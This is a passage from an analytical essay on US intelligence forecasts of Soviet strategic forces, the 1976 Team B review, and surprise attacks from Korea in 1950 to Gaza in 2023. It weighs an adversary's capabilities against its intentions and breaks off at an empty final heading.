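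According to a 1989 CIA review, the analysts also took seriously Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union would turn out missiles "like sausages". This was an odd mistake for planners who were supposed to disregard what an adversary said. Khrushchev had good reason to exaggerate, and the analysts had no photographs to check his claim against.

In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing intercontinental missiles for a long period, and US intelligence agencies drew opposite conclusions from the pause. Air Force intelligence argued that the tests had gone well and that the Soviets were already deploying the missile in quantity. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought, correctly, that the missile had problems. The CIA's forecasts were lower than the Air Force's, and the Army's and Navy's were much lower than the CIA's.

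Satellite photographs settled the question during 1961. Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first missile, the SS-6, and had decided to wait for a better one. Yet as late as June 1961, the NIE allowed for up to 400 missiles by mid-1964, and the Air Force allowed for up to 1,450 by mid-1966. The Soviet force did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

A defender of the maxim could reply that these were forecasts of what the Soviet Union could build, and that its decision to build four missiles does not prove it could not have built 500. The reply has some merit, since the figures were upper limits. But the missile had technical faults, so building 500 by 1961 was very probably beyond Soviet means as well. And if the figure did describe a maximum effort, anyone who treated it as the likely size of the force was assuming that Moscow had decided to make that effort.

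### The underestimates of the 1960s

In November 1961, with the missile gap over, American analysts tried to work out in a special estimate, SNIE 11-14-61, how many missiles the Soviet Union would want. Their material was unusually good because Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA, had supplied secret editions of the Soviet General Staff's journal.

The analysts considered three possible Soviet aims. Moscow might want to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike, but this would take thousands of missiles, and American bombers in the air and submarines at sea could still retaliate. It might want only enough missiles to destroy cities. The analysts thought Soviet leaders had rejected this option because such a force, though a powerful deterrent, would be inadequate in a general war. They concluded that Moscow would aim for a force between these two, large enough to attack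 American bomber bases and other lightly protected military sites, and perhaps some well-protected ones. From this they estimated a force of "several hundred" launchers in 1964–67.

By mid-1967 the Soviet Union had nearly 700 launchers, which could still be described as several hundred. The worse mistake was to imply that a force of that size would satisfy Soviet leaders, who had nearly twice as many launchers three years later. Penkovsky's documents gave the analysts a good picture of how Soviet officers argued about a future war, but the analysts wrote that the principles behind Soviet force goals were hard to discern and that they could only deduce them.

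The forecasts in the annual NIEs were then repeatedly too low. In 1963 analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by 1969. Garthoff puts the actual number at 858 in mid-1969, but the CIA's 1972 memorandum lists 968 at the end of 1968, so his figure is probably too low or belongs to an earlier date. Both figures exceed the forecast range. In 1964 the analysts predicted the same 400 to 700 for mid-1970 instead. They also agreed, without dissent, that Moscow was unlikely to try to match the United States in the total number of its bombers and missiles, and they held this view for another four years.

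Garthoff finds it hard to understand why. Analysts reasoned correctly that a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack. But the United States also wanted mainly to deter, and it had chosen to build more than 1,000. Soviet leaders could be expected to want a similar margin of safety, as well as equality for prestige. Here the analysts would have done better to assume that Moscow would behave as Washington did, although that assumption had misled them about bombers.

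Planning against the worst case would not have helped much either. A planner who took the top of the 1965 range would have prepared for 1,000 missiles in 1975 and faced 1,601. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the most alarming figures, estimated only 600 to 900 for mid-1970 in its 1964 dissent. A worst-case estimate depends on the range it comes from, and the analysts had based this range on the force they thought Moscow would find sufficient.

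According to the Wilson Center, officials in the Johnson administration and the intelligence agencies came to see the estimates as a problem, and the forecasts for 1966 and 1967 differed significantly. Team B, an outside panel that attacked the National Intelligence Estimates in 1976, suspected rivalry between the CIA and the armed services. By 1969 the analysts had accepted that Moscow wanted at least rough parity. In 1970 they projected several possible Soviet forces, from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. The eventual total of 1,601 fell within that range, but Garthoff thought the range was too wide to be of much use.

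### What photographs could correct

A future force consists of weapons already in service, weapons under construction and weapons not yet begun. Analysts could count finished launchers and building sites in photographs without knowing Soviet motives. But the number of launchers the Soviet Union would begin the following year depended on what its leaders decided, so forecasting that number required a guess about their intentions.

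According to the CIA's 1972 memorandum, the Soviet Union had 968 intercontinental launchers in service at the end of 1968 and about 330 under construction, roughly 1,300 in all. By mid-1970 it had 1,371 in service. An analyst who knew of every launcher under construction in 1968 and added them to the finished ones would have been about 5% too low. This method would have been much less useful in October 1964, when about 209 launchers were in service, because about 85% of the mid-1970 force entered service after that forecast.

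Better photographs did not produce better long-range forecasts. The NIEs of 1963 and 1966 were accurate about the current Soviet force and the next year or two, but far too low for later years. In her introduction to *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996), Steury's collection of declassified estimates, CIA chief historian Kay Oliver wrote that evidence about current and near-term forces was more solid, while projecting future ones was "inherently a taller order".

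A count can also be wrong if the evidence is poor. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The current US National Intelligence Estimate put the number at 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, ordered a new study, during which the American services often could not justify their figures. Analysts had assumed that Soviet divisions were at 70% of full strength on average, but the true figure was about half that. The divisions they could observe best, in East Germany, were among the closest to full strength. Analysts concluded in the new estimate that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". He had exaggerated his missile force but not his troop numbers, so it would have been a mistake either to accept all his claims or to dismiss them all.

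### The CIA's own reviews

The CIA reviewed these forecasts in two studies, both now declassified. In February 1976 Robert Hewitt and two colleagues completed *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, which covers the NIEs of 1966 to 1975. They judged separately how well analysts had detected new weapons, followed their deployment, forecast the size of forces, foreseen technical improvements and understood Soviet motives.

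The analysts did best when they had something to observe. They usually identified a new weapon and its main characteristics soon after testing began, well before it was ready for use. They also tracked deployment well, apart from some trouble in the mid-1960s. They were less successful at foreseeing improvements. For example, they predicted that the Soviets would fit several warheads to one missile, but nobody foresaw that Soviet engineers would greatly enlarge the missiles without widening the silos.

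Hewitt and his colleagues found the worst errors in forecasts of how large a force Moscow wanted. They thought the estimators had given too much weight to the difficulty of competing with the United States and had overestimated Soviet fears of provoking a new round of American deployments. The estimators had also underestimated the political, institutional and above all military pressure inside the Soviet Union to keep building, partly because they doubted that more missiles would have real military use.

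The same estimators had overestimated Soviet missile defences. They knew that the existing system was weak, but the Soviets had deployed expensive and flawed defences before, so the estimators expected them to protect other important targets as well as Moscow. In the late 1960s some NIEs mentioned the possibility of 7,000 defensive missile launchers, but in April 1972 there were 64, all around Moscow. The analysts of the 1960s relied on a picture of Soviet aims that led them to underestimate offensive forces and overestimate defensive ones, so complacency about Soviet power alone does not explain their errors.

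The 1976 review often had to compare old estimates with newer ones, which is a weakness. Hewitt and his colleagues could count launchers, but for the accuracy of Soviet missiles they had only the agencies' latest opinion, and they said their verdict depended on it. The agencies later overestimated Soviet accuracy, from 1977 to 1980, and did not realize it until about 1983, so a reviewer working in 1980 would have marked a correct forecast as too low.

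The CIA's April 1989 review, *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, covers a longer period and relies more on counting. It compares successive NIE projections with the number of missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later deployed, the number of warheads they carried, and how quickly new weapons replaced old ones.

Forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers became accurate in the 1970s, mainly because of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). From 1971, analysts based their projections on the ceilings under negotiation and assumed that the Soviet Union would keep to them. An arms agreement is evidence about intentions, and it improved forecasts of capability more than a decade of satellite photographs had. After the United States failed to ratify a second treaty, signed in 1979, analysts stopped assuming that its limits would hold, and their projections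 again ran well above the forces the Soviet Union deployed.

Warhead forecasts also did well between 1970 and 1977, when the actual number always fell within the forecast range, but this was partly luck. In the mid-1970s, analysts expected each submarine missile to carry about half as many warheads as it did, and they expected new missiles to arrive much faster than they did. These errors offset each other, so a review that checked only the total number of warheads would have missed both.

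The speed of modernization was hardest to forecast. In 1975 analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would replace more than 90% of its missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced less than 60%. They overestimated the pace in every NIE from 1974 to 1986. Of 17 weapon systems whose arrival they had predicted since 1970, ten came later than forecast, six on time and one earlier. If analysts had been equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that at least ten of the eleven mistimed systems would come late was about 0.6%. That calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, which they were not, but the bias is clear enough.

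The 1989 reviewers gave three reasons for the early dates: analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, Moscow had slowed some programmes to comply with arms control, and other programmes had run into technical trouble. Analysts had also missed the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as it happened, then used it as a guide to how fast the Soviets would deploy new missiles. The Soviets never built at that rate again. The reviewers recommended comparing each new forecast with all those of the previous ten years, because small annual corrections can hide a lasting error. The forecasts of medium-range missiles between 1960 and 1962 are an example of this problem.

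### Scores, costs and deterrence

Sherman Kent's estimators held what they called post-mortems on important NIEs, but a description quoted in Marchio (2016), *How good is your batting average?*, presents these as a search for gaps in knowledge, which is different from measuring accuracy. Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, admitted that when people asked him how accurate the estimates were, his answer was usually vague and unconvincing. Accuracy is hard to measure partly because analysts have to decide what counts as an error, and how large an error it is, when a weapon predicted for 1970 appears in 1971. The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* raised this question and conceded that its own answers were subjective. The question hardly affects the largest errors, such as an estimate of 500 missiles when there were four.

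It is harder to say whether the overestimates did any good. They might have led the United States to build weapons that deterred an attack, but comparing forecasts with Soviet launchers cannot show whether Moscow considered an attack and gave it up. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States in the late 1950s, when the forecasts were too high, or in the mid-1960s, when they were too low. The underestimates did not lead to the disaster predicted in the argument for "over insurance", but this was a mild test because the United States already had a large missile force.

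The reviews do not estimate what the overestimates cost either. That would require working out which weapons Washington would not have built if the forecasts had been right. Garthoff judges that several smaller errors of the 1950s, such as those about submarines and fighter aircraft, had no important influence on national policy, but he gives no cost for the bomber and missile gaps. In the introduction to Steury's volume, Oliver credits intelligence monitoring with making the arms competition cheaper than it might have been, but also gives no figure.

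The overestimates of 1957–61 may have helped cause the Soviet missile build-up that analysts failed to foresee a few years later. Garthoff thinks Soviet leaders wanted to match an American force of more than 1,000 missiles, and fear of a missile gap may have been one reason the United States built so many.

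## The Team B dispute of 1976

By the mid-1970s, the low missile forecasts of the previous decade had led some of President Ford's advisers to distrust the National Intelligence Estimates. They obtained an outside review of NIE 11-3/8, the annual estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental war. The best-known group of reviewers, usually called Team B, argued in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the estimators had paid too much attention to weapons and too little to what the weapons were for. This is nearly the opposite of the advice people sometimes attribute to Team B, that the government should look at what the Soviet Union could do and forget what it wanted.

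### How the outsiders got in

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of executives, retired officers, scientists and public figures who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the president. They included the physicist Edward Teller and Robert Galvin, the head of Motorola. *Team B* (Pipes, 1986), a memoir by the Harvard historian who led the Team B reviewers, gives several reasons for the board's unease. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had published evidence in 1974 that the agencies persistently underestimated Soviet forces. The CIA had also raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%.

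The new spending figure showed that the forces already counted were taking nearly twice the share of Soviet output that analysts had supposed. It added no missiles to the count, so it was weaker evidence of a threat than it looked. The higher share could be a sign of determination, but also of an economy under strain.

In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed that outsiders study the same data as the agencies and write a competing analysis. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted with the support of the other agency heads. The CIA then reviewed its own record, very probably in the Hewitt study. A board official later said this review was so critical that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the experiment. The board renewed its proposal in April 1976 and agreed on the rules with Bush by June, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's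 *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

There were three B teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied defences against low-flying aircraft, and Pipes's team studied Soviet strategic objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers only to his. The "A team" consisted of the officials already drafting that year's NIE.

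The two technical teams had narrower questions, but they too lacked some of the evidence they needed. At a joint meeting in September, Roland Herbst of the accuracy team argued that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the NIE estimated, but he admitted that there were no data on the guidance systems of two of the most important new missiles. A member of the air defence team thought Soviet defences could reduce an American bomber force to 10–15% of its original strength. He also noted that Soviet exercises put less emphasis on low-altitude defence than he would have expected.

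Pipes's team was one-sided by design, because the organisers wanted analysts known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. Pipes took two Air Force generals from a list of CIA candidates and proposed most of the others himself. They included Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68. When Pipes asked whether he should act as a judge or an advocate, officials told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make the strongest case he could.

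The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that on 18 August the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the NIE made unwarranted assumptions, for example that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive, although the CIA would not finish assembling their library of documents until the following Monday. Pipes later denied that the team had reached its conclusions before studying the evidence. Some members already knew the estimates well, but the team had clearly settled its verdict on the NIE very early.

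### What Team B objected to

American agencies learned about Soviet forces mainly from satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which Team B called "hard data". Analysts could describe a missile in detail from this data without learning why Moscow had built it. Team B thought the agencies had written more about each Soviet intercontinental missile than about the purpose of the whole force, and had neglected "soft" evidence such as military journals, speeches to party officials and Russian history.

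Team B also argued that data are of no use unless an analyst makes some judgement about the adversary's aims. Pipes later used the example of a knife, which gives a chef and a gang leader the same capability. An analyst who declines to discuss purposes will assume one without noticing, and will probably assume that the adversary thinks as he does. Team B called this mirror-imaging. Smith had warned of such hidden assumptions twenty years earlier, but Team B added a prediction about what analysts would assume.

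Team B's main example was mutual assured destruction, the American doctrine that each side is safe as long as it could still devastate the other after a surprise attack. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set the required damage at a fifth to a third of the Soviet population and half to three-quarters of Soviet industry. The doctrine treated anything more as redundant. Team B accused the estimators of assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned the same way and would stop building weapons once they could retaliate. It also thought the estimators had wrongly supposed that Moscow wanted to move money from arms to consumer goods.

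Even the layout of the estimates could reflect an American assumption. In 1969 the drafters moved Soviet medium bombers and medium-range missiles into a separate section on "peripheral" forces, explaining that the Pentagon classified them similarly. Soviet planners did not divide their forces this way, and had placed some intercontinental missiles where they could hit Europe and China as well as the United States.

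Team B wanted estimators to study Soviet intentions openly, alongside capabilities. It recommended that they combine the technical data with Soviet writings, say where they were comparing Soviet forces with American ones, and attach a review of their past two to ten years of forecasts. It also wanted a new outside team to challenge the estimates, perhaps every two years.

On particular weapons, though, Team B often did argue from capability, which makes the popular misreading of its work partly understandable. The new SS-20 missile could reach Europe but not America, and it shared its first two stages with an intercontinental missile, the SS-16. Team B warned that the Soviet Union could add the third stage and quickly turn the whole force against the United States, but it had no direct evidence that Moscow planned to do so.

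### From weapons to aims

The team's own account of Soviet aims comes down to four steps:

1. Soviet military writings treat nuclear war as something a country can fight and win, and leaders in an authoritarian state must mean roughly what they tell their own officials.
2. The Soviet Union is building what such a doctrine requires, including large and increasingly accurate missiles, more than 700 hardened command facilities, and a civil defence programme costing about a billion dollars a year.
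3. These programmes go beyond what deterrence needs.
4. Soviet leaders therefore want superiority, and will become bolder as they approach it.

The build-up is weak evidence of Soviet aims. A general staff that hopes to win a nuclear war needs hardened command posts to keep directing it. A government that fears an American first strike needs them to make sure its order to retaliate gets through. A government that expects neither, but remembers the German surprise attack of 1941, needs them as insurance. Shelters fit all three motives equally well, and a large missile force does too, up to a point.

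Suppose, as an invented example, that a government seeking superiority has a 90% chance of hardening its command posts, and one seeking only a secure deterrent has an 80% chance. An analyst who considers the two aims equally likely and then sees hardened command posts should raise the probability of superiority only from 50% to 53%.

Team B replied that the estimators examined each programme in isolation and missed their cumulative effect. It presented papers on ten subjects, from missiles to anti-satellite tests. If ten observations each favoured superiority by the same nine-to-eight margin, the analyst would put its probability at about 76%. But that calculation assumes the observations are independent. A government determined to insure itself thoroughly would probably order most of the ten programmes, so seeing a second programme adds much less evidence than seeing the first.

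Team B also conceded that the United States needed forces for more than assured destruction. A Soviet analyst using the team's reasoning could have concluded that Washington was seeking superiority.

Soviet doctrine was better evidence for Team B's view. It discussed how to win a war, which would not be expected if Moscow was content with deterrence, as the estimators believed. But armies everywhere write about how to win, since that is their job if war comes, so the doctrine doesn't show that Soviet political leaders expected victory or would risk a war to get it.

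Team B trusted what Soviet leaders told their own officials and discounted their reassurances to Westerners, which is sensible within limits. But it also attributed Soviet caution to weakness, and Soviet interest in arms control to a wish to hold America back. With restraint and negotiation explained this way, hardly any Soviet behaviour could count as evidence against its view.

### The agencies' reply

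The teams met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. The agency had sent junior analysts to argue against generals and former ambassadors, and by Pipes's account one of them sat with his mouth open, unable to answer a question. Both sides briefed the advisory board on 2 December, and Pipes recalled that the A team's estimate agreed with his on every essential point. The official who had run the estimates disputed this in a letter to the magazine that published Pipes's memoir. He said the agencies had been growing more worried about Soviet aims for several years as the evidence built up, and had accepted only some of the teams' points in 1976. Team B's own report supports him, since it quotes the 1975 NIE as already raising the "elusive question" of whether Moscow wanted superiority.

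In February 1977, intelligence staff who had reviewed the estimates since 1960 upheld much of the mirror-imaging charge in a draft appraisal, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). Soviet leaders had toyed with assured destruction under Khrushchev, they wrote, but had discarded it in the mid-1960s, and analysts could have learned this from writings available at the time. The Soviet missile force had grown out of the artillery, and analysts who had studied that history would have been more likely to expect Moscow to want more missiles than its opponent. This concession suggests that better evidence about intentions would have improved the forecasts of the 1960s.

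The staff also partly accepted the complaint about hidden comparisons of American and Soviet strength. In the recent estimates they sampled, about half of these comparisons had reasonable support. Their example of one without it was the judgement that most American bombers on alert would survive a submarine missile attack throughout the next ten years. Readers were partly to blame, since the State Department and the National Security Council staff had shown little interest in the agencies' views on Soviet policy.

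But the staff thought Team B's account of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented". They also doubted its suggestion that estimators had played down the threat in order to protect détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. They thought the forecasts were low because analysts had focused too much on the programmes then under way and had lacked data on what might limit the Soviet arms industry. The staff belonged to the organisation under attack, so their criticisms of the estimates deserve more weight than their defence of the estimators' motives.

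### The Senate inquiry

Newspapers began reporting on the exercise in October 1976, before the teams finished, and several critics accused Team B of trying to wreck arms control. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings on 16 February 1978. It considered outside review legitimate and found the two technical teams the most useful, because they and the agencies had learned from each other. The committee concluded that Pipes's team had made some valid criticisms, but that the choice of its members had predetermined the outcome and that it had spent much of its effort on old estimates instead of writing an alternative to the current one.

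The committee was close to Team B on the central question of method. It complained that the agencies often gave most attention to a nuclear attack, the least likely Soviet action, and too little to Soviet intentions and to activity short of war. It called questions of intention the most important in estimating, and wanted analysts to set out competing judgements with the assumptions behind them. It also wanted future outside panels to include a range of opinion.

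Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for political pressure to make the NIE gloomier. He also objected to making worst-case analysis the mainstay of an estimate, though he saw value in it as a supplement. He thought the CIA director should tell the president both what an adversary might do and what it would probably do. The Army later followed a similar practice, developing both a most dangerous and a most likely enemy course of action.

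Hart's objection applies to both the question Team B was asked and the answer it gave. The organisers had asked whether a good case could be made for a more threatening view of Soviet aims. When evidence is ambiguous, a capable advocate can make a good case for several views, so a panel asked to find a more reassuring interpretation might also have succeeded.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He wrote that the purpose had been to find out why earlier estimates were too low, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. In 1962 a similar exercise might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for using critics, but critics chosen because of the last error are likely to push the next estimate in the opposite direction. By 1976 the agencies were already overestimating the pace of Soviet modernization.

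Senator Malcolm Wallop thought the committee had avoided the main issue by refusing to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so an inquiry into procedure could not determine it.

Pipes made the same complaint, writing that nobody would dismiss a doctor's diagnosis because of the doctor's motives, yet the press had asked about Team B's motives and hardly ever whether its conclusion was true. He also had grounds to complain about the inquiry. A retired CIA officer had drafted the committee's report, and the team's leading members saw it only after Pipes asked to read it. The committee then dropped several accusations, including an accusation of collusion with the advisory board. Pipes was right that a biased panel can reach a true conclusion, but readers who cannot see secret evidence have to rely on the people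 who can, so they have reason to care how a panel was chosen.

Pipes also pointed to the team's later influence on the Carter and Reagan administrations. That influence shows that officials found the team's view persuasive, not that it was correct. Team B still has admirers, including the National Institute for Public Policy, whose introduction to recent excerpts from the team's report claims that some of the faults the report identified persist in American assessments of adversaries.

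### The predictions and what followed

The Backfire, a Soviet bomber that entered service in the 1970s, caused the sharpest dispute over a single weapon. If it could attack the United States, it belonged in the arms control talks. Most of the agencies estimated its unrefuelled radius at about 2,800 nautical miles, while a new CIA analysis gave 1,850 to 2,100. Team B thought this disagreement hardly mattered, because every Backfire seen so far had a refuelling probe, and two refuellings would raise even the lowest estimate above 3,000. The United States planned to refuel its own FB-111, which had a shorter unrefuelled range, in the same way.

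Team B's point about the Backfire's capability was fair. But as the team acknowledged, the Soviet air force had few tankers, rarely practised refuelling, and had not flown Backfires to the Arctic bases that a raid on America would probably require. This suggested that the aircraft was meant for targets in Europe, in China and at sea. Team B nevertheless inferred an intention to strike more distant targets from the size of the fleet it expected. It forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, which, together with a smaller new bomber, would be too many for targets near the Soviet Union alone. Anne Cahn, a former arms control official, reported in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993) that the Soviet Union had 235 Backfires in 1984.

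The agencies moved towards the Herbst team's view of missile accuracy and then overestimated that accuracy in 1977–80. The timing does not prove that the outsiders caused the error. But the Senate committee had praised the technical teams without checking whether they were right, which is what Wallop had warned about.

Team B's reasoning about submarines was its worst. The 1975 NIE gave the Soviet navy little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B noted that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without sound, and found the lack of a working system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. No such system is known to have threatened American submarines in that period. Team B had a better argument when it objected that the NIE had treated the chance of Soviet success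 as almost nil when American analysts understood so little of the research.

Team B also thought it hard to overestimate the scale of Soviet work on lasers and particle beams for missile defence. The effort was real, but it did not produce a defence that could stop an American missile attack. Research spending shows that a government is interested in a weapon but is poor evidence that the weapon will work.

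Team B saw a possible threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983", because Moscow might find its build-up too costly to sustain and be tempted to use its advantage before the West caught up. NSC 68 had similarly set 1954 as the year of greatest danger. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but Moscow did not attack the United States or its NATO allies. This alone does not show that Team B was wrong, because it had described only a possibility and the West was rearming. The course of the build-up is a better test. Team B had written that the civilian economy was not constraining Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so soon, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976.

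Garthoff judged that almost all of the team's criticisms of the NIE had proved wrong. That is fair for most of the team's claims about weapons, but too harsh for its criticism of mirror-imaging, which the agencies' own staff had largely accepted.

### What Soviet officers said afterwards

After the Cold War, John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former Soviet officers, weapons designers and officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. Their findings support Team B on one important point. The Soviet military had not adopted assured destruction as its doctrine and planned to fight a nuclear war if one came.

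But the interviews contradict the team's conclusion that Soviet leaders believed they could win. The political leaders and senior officers knew that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and the study found that American analysts had underestimated how strongly this deterred them. General Andrian Danilevich said that in a 1972 exercise, Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. He said Brezhnev was visibly frightened and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

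These men were speaking after their state had collapsed and had reasons to present its leaders as peaceful. Their account of the build-up is harder to dismiss as self-justification because it is unflattering. They said the arms industry had used its political influence to produce more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, including some that commanders did not want. Team B had treated the size of the arsenal as a sign of Soviet leaders' aims, but the industry's influence apparently accounted for part of it.

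## Surprise attacks and attacks that never came

The Soviet attack that American estimators feared never came. Defenders of the maxim usually cite wars that began with a surprise attack, in which the victim saw the enemy's troops but explained them away. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, Azar Gat (2024) lists thirteen twentieth-century wars that began by surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He believes that these were the century's only attempts to open a war by surprise, and that all succeeded.

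### China enters Korea, 1950

In October 1950 a United Nations army under General Douglas MacArthur was chasing the defeated North Koreans towards the Yalu river, the border with China. American intelligence knew that China had several hundred thousand soldiers across the river in Manchuria. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops entered North Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing.

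CIA analysts considered capability and intention separately in an estimate of 12 October 1950. They thought Chinese ground forces could intervene effectively, though not necessarily decisively. But they thought China probably would not intervene that year unless Moscow had decided on a world war, because the best moment had passed and China's leaders feared a war with the United States. Three days later MacArthur told President Truman there was very little chance of intervention. He thought only 50,000 to 60,000 Chinese troops could get across the Yalu, and that without an air force they would be slaughtered if they marched on Pyongyang.

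Chinese troops began crossing into Korea on 19 October, marching at night and hiding by day. They fought some sharp battles, then broke off in early November. When MacArthur resumed his advance on 24 November, his headquarters estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in Korea. There were closer to 300,000, and within a month they had driven his army out of North Korea.

The Americans had therefore seen the army in Manchuria but missed most of the army in front of them. A commander planning against the number of troops in Manchuria would probably have halted at the narrow waist of the peninsula and closed the gap between the two halves of his force. He would have lost few men and spent little money by doing so, but he would have had to give up, at least for a time, the unification of Korea, which MacArthur's offensive failed to achieve anyway.

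### Egypt and Syria attack Israel, October 1973

Israel had built its army on the assumption that it would get a warning before a war. In *Strategic Surprise* (2025), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Avner Barnea describes how the first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, argued for this against his chief of staff. Ben-Gurion's case was that Israel could develop its economy only if it kept a small regular army and called up reservists when intelligence officers saw a war coming. This meant that Israel had to rely on judgements of its enemies' intentions.

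In September and early October 1973, Egypt and Syria massed their forces in plain view. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, believed that Egypt was holding an exercise, as it had for years. It believed that Syria feared an Israeli attack, because the Israeli air force had shot down twelve Syrian aircraft on 13 September. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, later found that behind these readings lay an assumption, which became known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

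Aman was roughly right about the military balance, but the war it thought Egypt would lose was larger than the one Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned. Sadat wanted to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal and force a negotiation, and his army could do that without the aircraft.

Israel did plan partly by capability. In the week before the war, despite Aman's assessment, the army sent an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, where there was no room to retreat, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat believes that this reinforcement and the earlier move of a reserve brigade to a camp nearer the front saved the Golan. The reserve brigade had moved during an alert in the spring of 1973, which looked like a false alarm at the time because no war followed. Evidence about intentions also helped. On the night before the attack, Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who spied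 for Israel, warned that war was coming, and Israel began calling up its reserves the next morning.

Planning strictly against capabilities would have required Israel to mobilize its reserves, which made up most of its army, whenever Egypt held a large exercise. Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, later compared the problem to choosing between two parrots, one that predicts war every day and one that predicts peace and is right for thousands of days. The Agranat Commission did not tell Israel to disregard intentions. In Barnea's view, its most substantial recommendation was that the prime minister should have an independent intelligence adviser. The only man to take the post resigned after a year, and no prime minister has replaced him.

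### Hamas attacks Israel, 7 October 2023

Israelis drew the lesson that they should organize their defence around an adversary's capabilities and not only its assessed intentions. According to Foreign Affairs' *Why Israel Slept* (2023), they departed from this lesson at the Gaza border. About 5,000 attackers crossed the border on the morning of 7 October. All Israel News puts the number of soldiers facing them at fewer than 700. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

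Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's invasion plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall, years before the October 7 attack. Officers thought the plan unrealistic. They believed that fighting in May 2021 had deterred Hamas and that its leader, Yahya Sinwar, was a pragmatist, according to a summary of the army's inquiry by FDD (2025), an American think tank. "V", a non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit, emailed her superiors that Hamas had practised the operation, so it was "no longer a plan only on paper" (quoted in a study of the failure by IDA, an American defence research institute). Senior officers dismissed her warnings, according to *At conference 3 years after Oct. 7* (Fabian, 2026).

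Gat sets out their reasons in a later review, INSS's *What explains the October 7 surprise?* (2025). All armies keep plans that they never carry out. Hamas's exercises looked like a way of keeping its men ready and motivated, and Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another Gaza group. But Bernis's method would have kept Jericho Wall on the list, however unrealistic it seemed.

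Official investigators blamed errors about Hamas's capabilities as well as its intentions. The army's summary, quoted in CBS News' *Israel's army underestimated Hamas' capabilities before Oct. 7 attack*, refers to "a fundamental misunderstanding of the enemy" and says that the army expected an early warning before any large offensive. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that analysts had concentrated on Hamas's intentions at the expense of its capabilities. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) quotes a military official who told reporters, "We did not even imagine such a scenario." His statement is hard to reconcile with Jericho Wall, unless he meant the scale of the attack. A later committee led by a reserve general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 inquiries and found no shortage of information. According to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF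 blindness*, the committee believed that proper analysis should have led to an alert.

Benson (2026) notes in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* that the army's investigation of itself did not examine decisions by political leaders. Some of those decisions may have mattered a good deal. Three months before the attack, according to Ynet, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the army to shift its attention to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues more generally that leaders' political priorities determine which warnings they heed, and that no technical or organizational reform can change this. If so, a rule to plan against capabilities would not change it either, because the same leaders would decide which capabilities to prepare against. A bill to set up a state commission of inquiry passed only its preliminary reading in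 November 2026.

Putting the border troops on alert at dawn would have taken fewer resources than any other precaution. Officers saw signs of unusual activity during the night but kept the alert level low to avoid exposing their sources. Gat considers this decision perhaps the most important single cause of the disaster. A permanent garrison meant to stop 5,000 raiders without warning would have required far more resources. It might also have been too small, because the army would have based its size on an underestimate of what Hamas could do.

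Before the attacks in Korea and on Israel in 1973 and 2023, the victims judged intentions largely from net capability. They expected no attack because they thought the enemy would lose, or at least gain too little. A planner who looked at net capabilities instead of intentions would have made the same mistake. Gross capability would have been a better guide in Korea and on the Golan, where the forces were visible, but less so at Gaza.

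### What Israel has decided since

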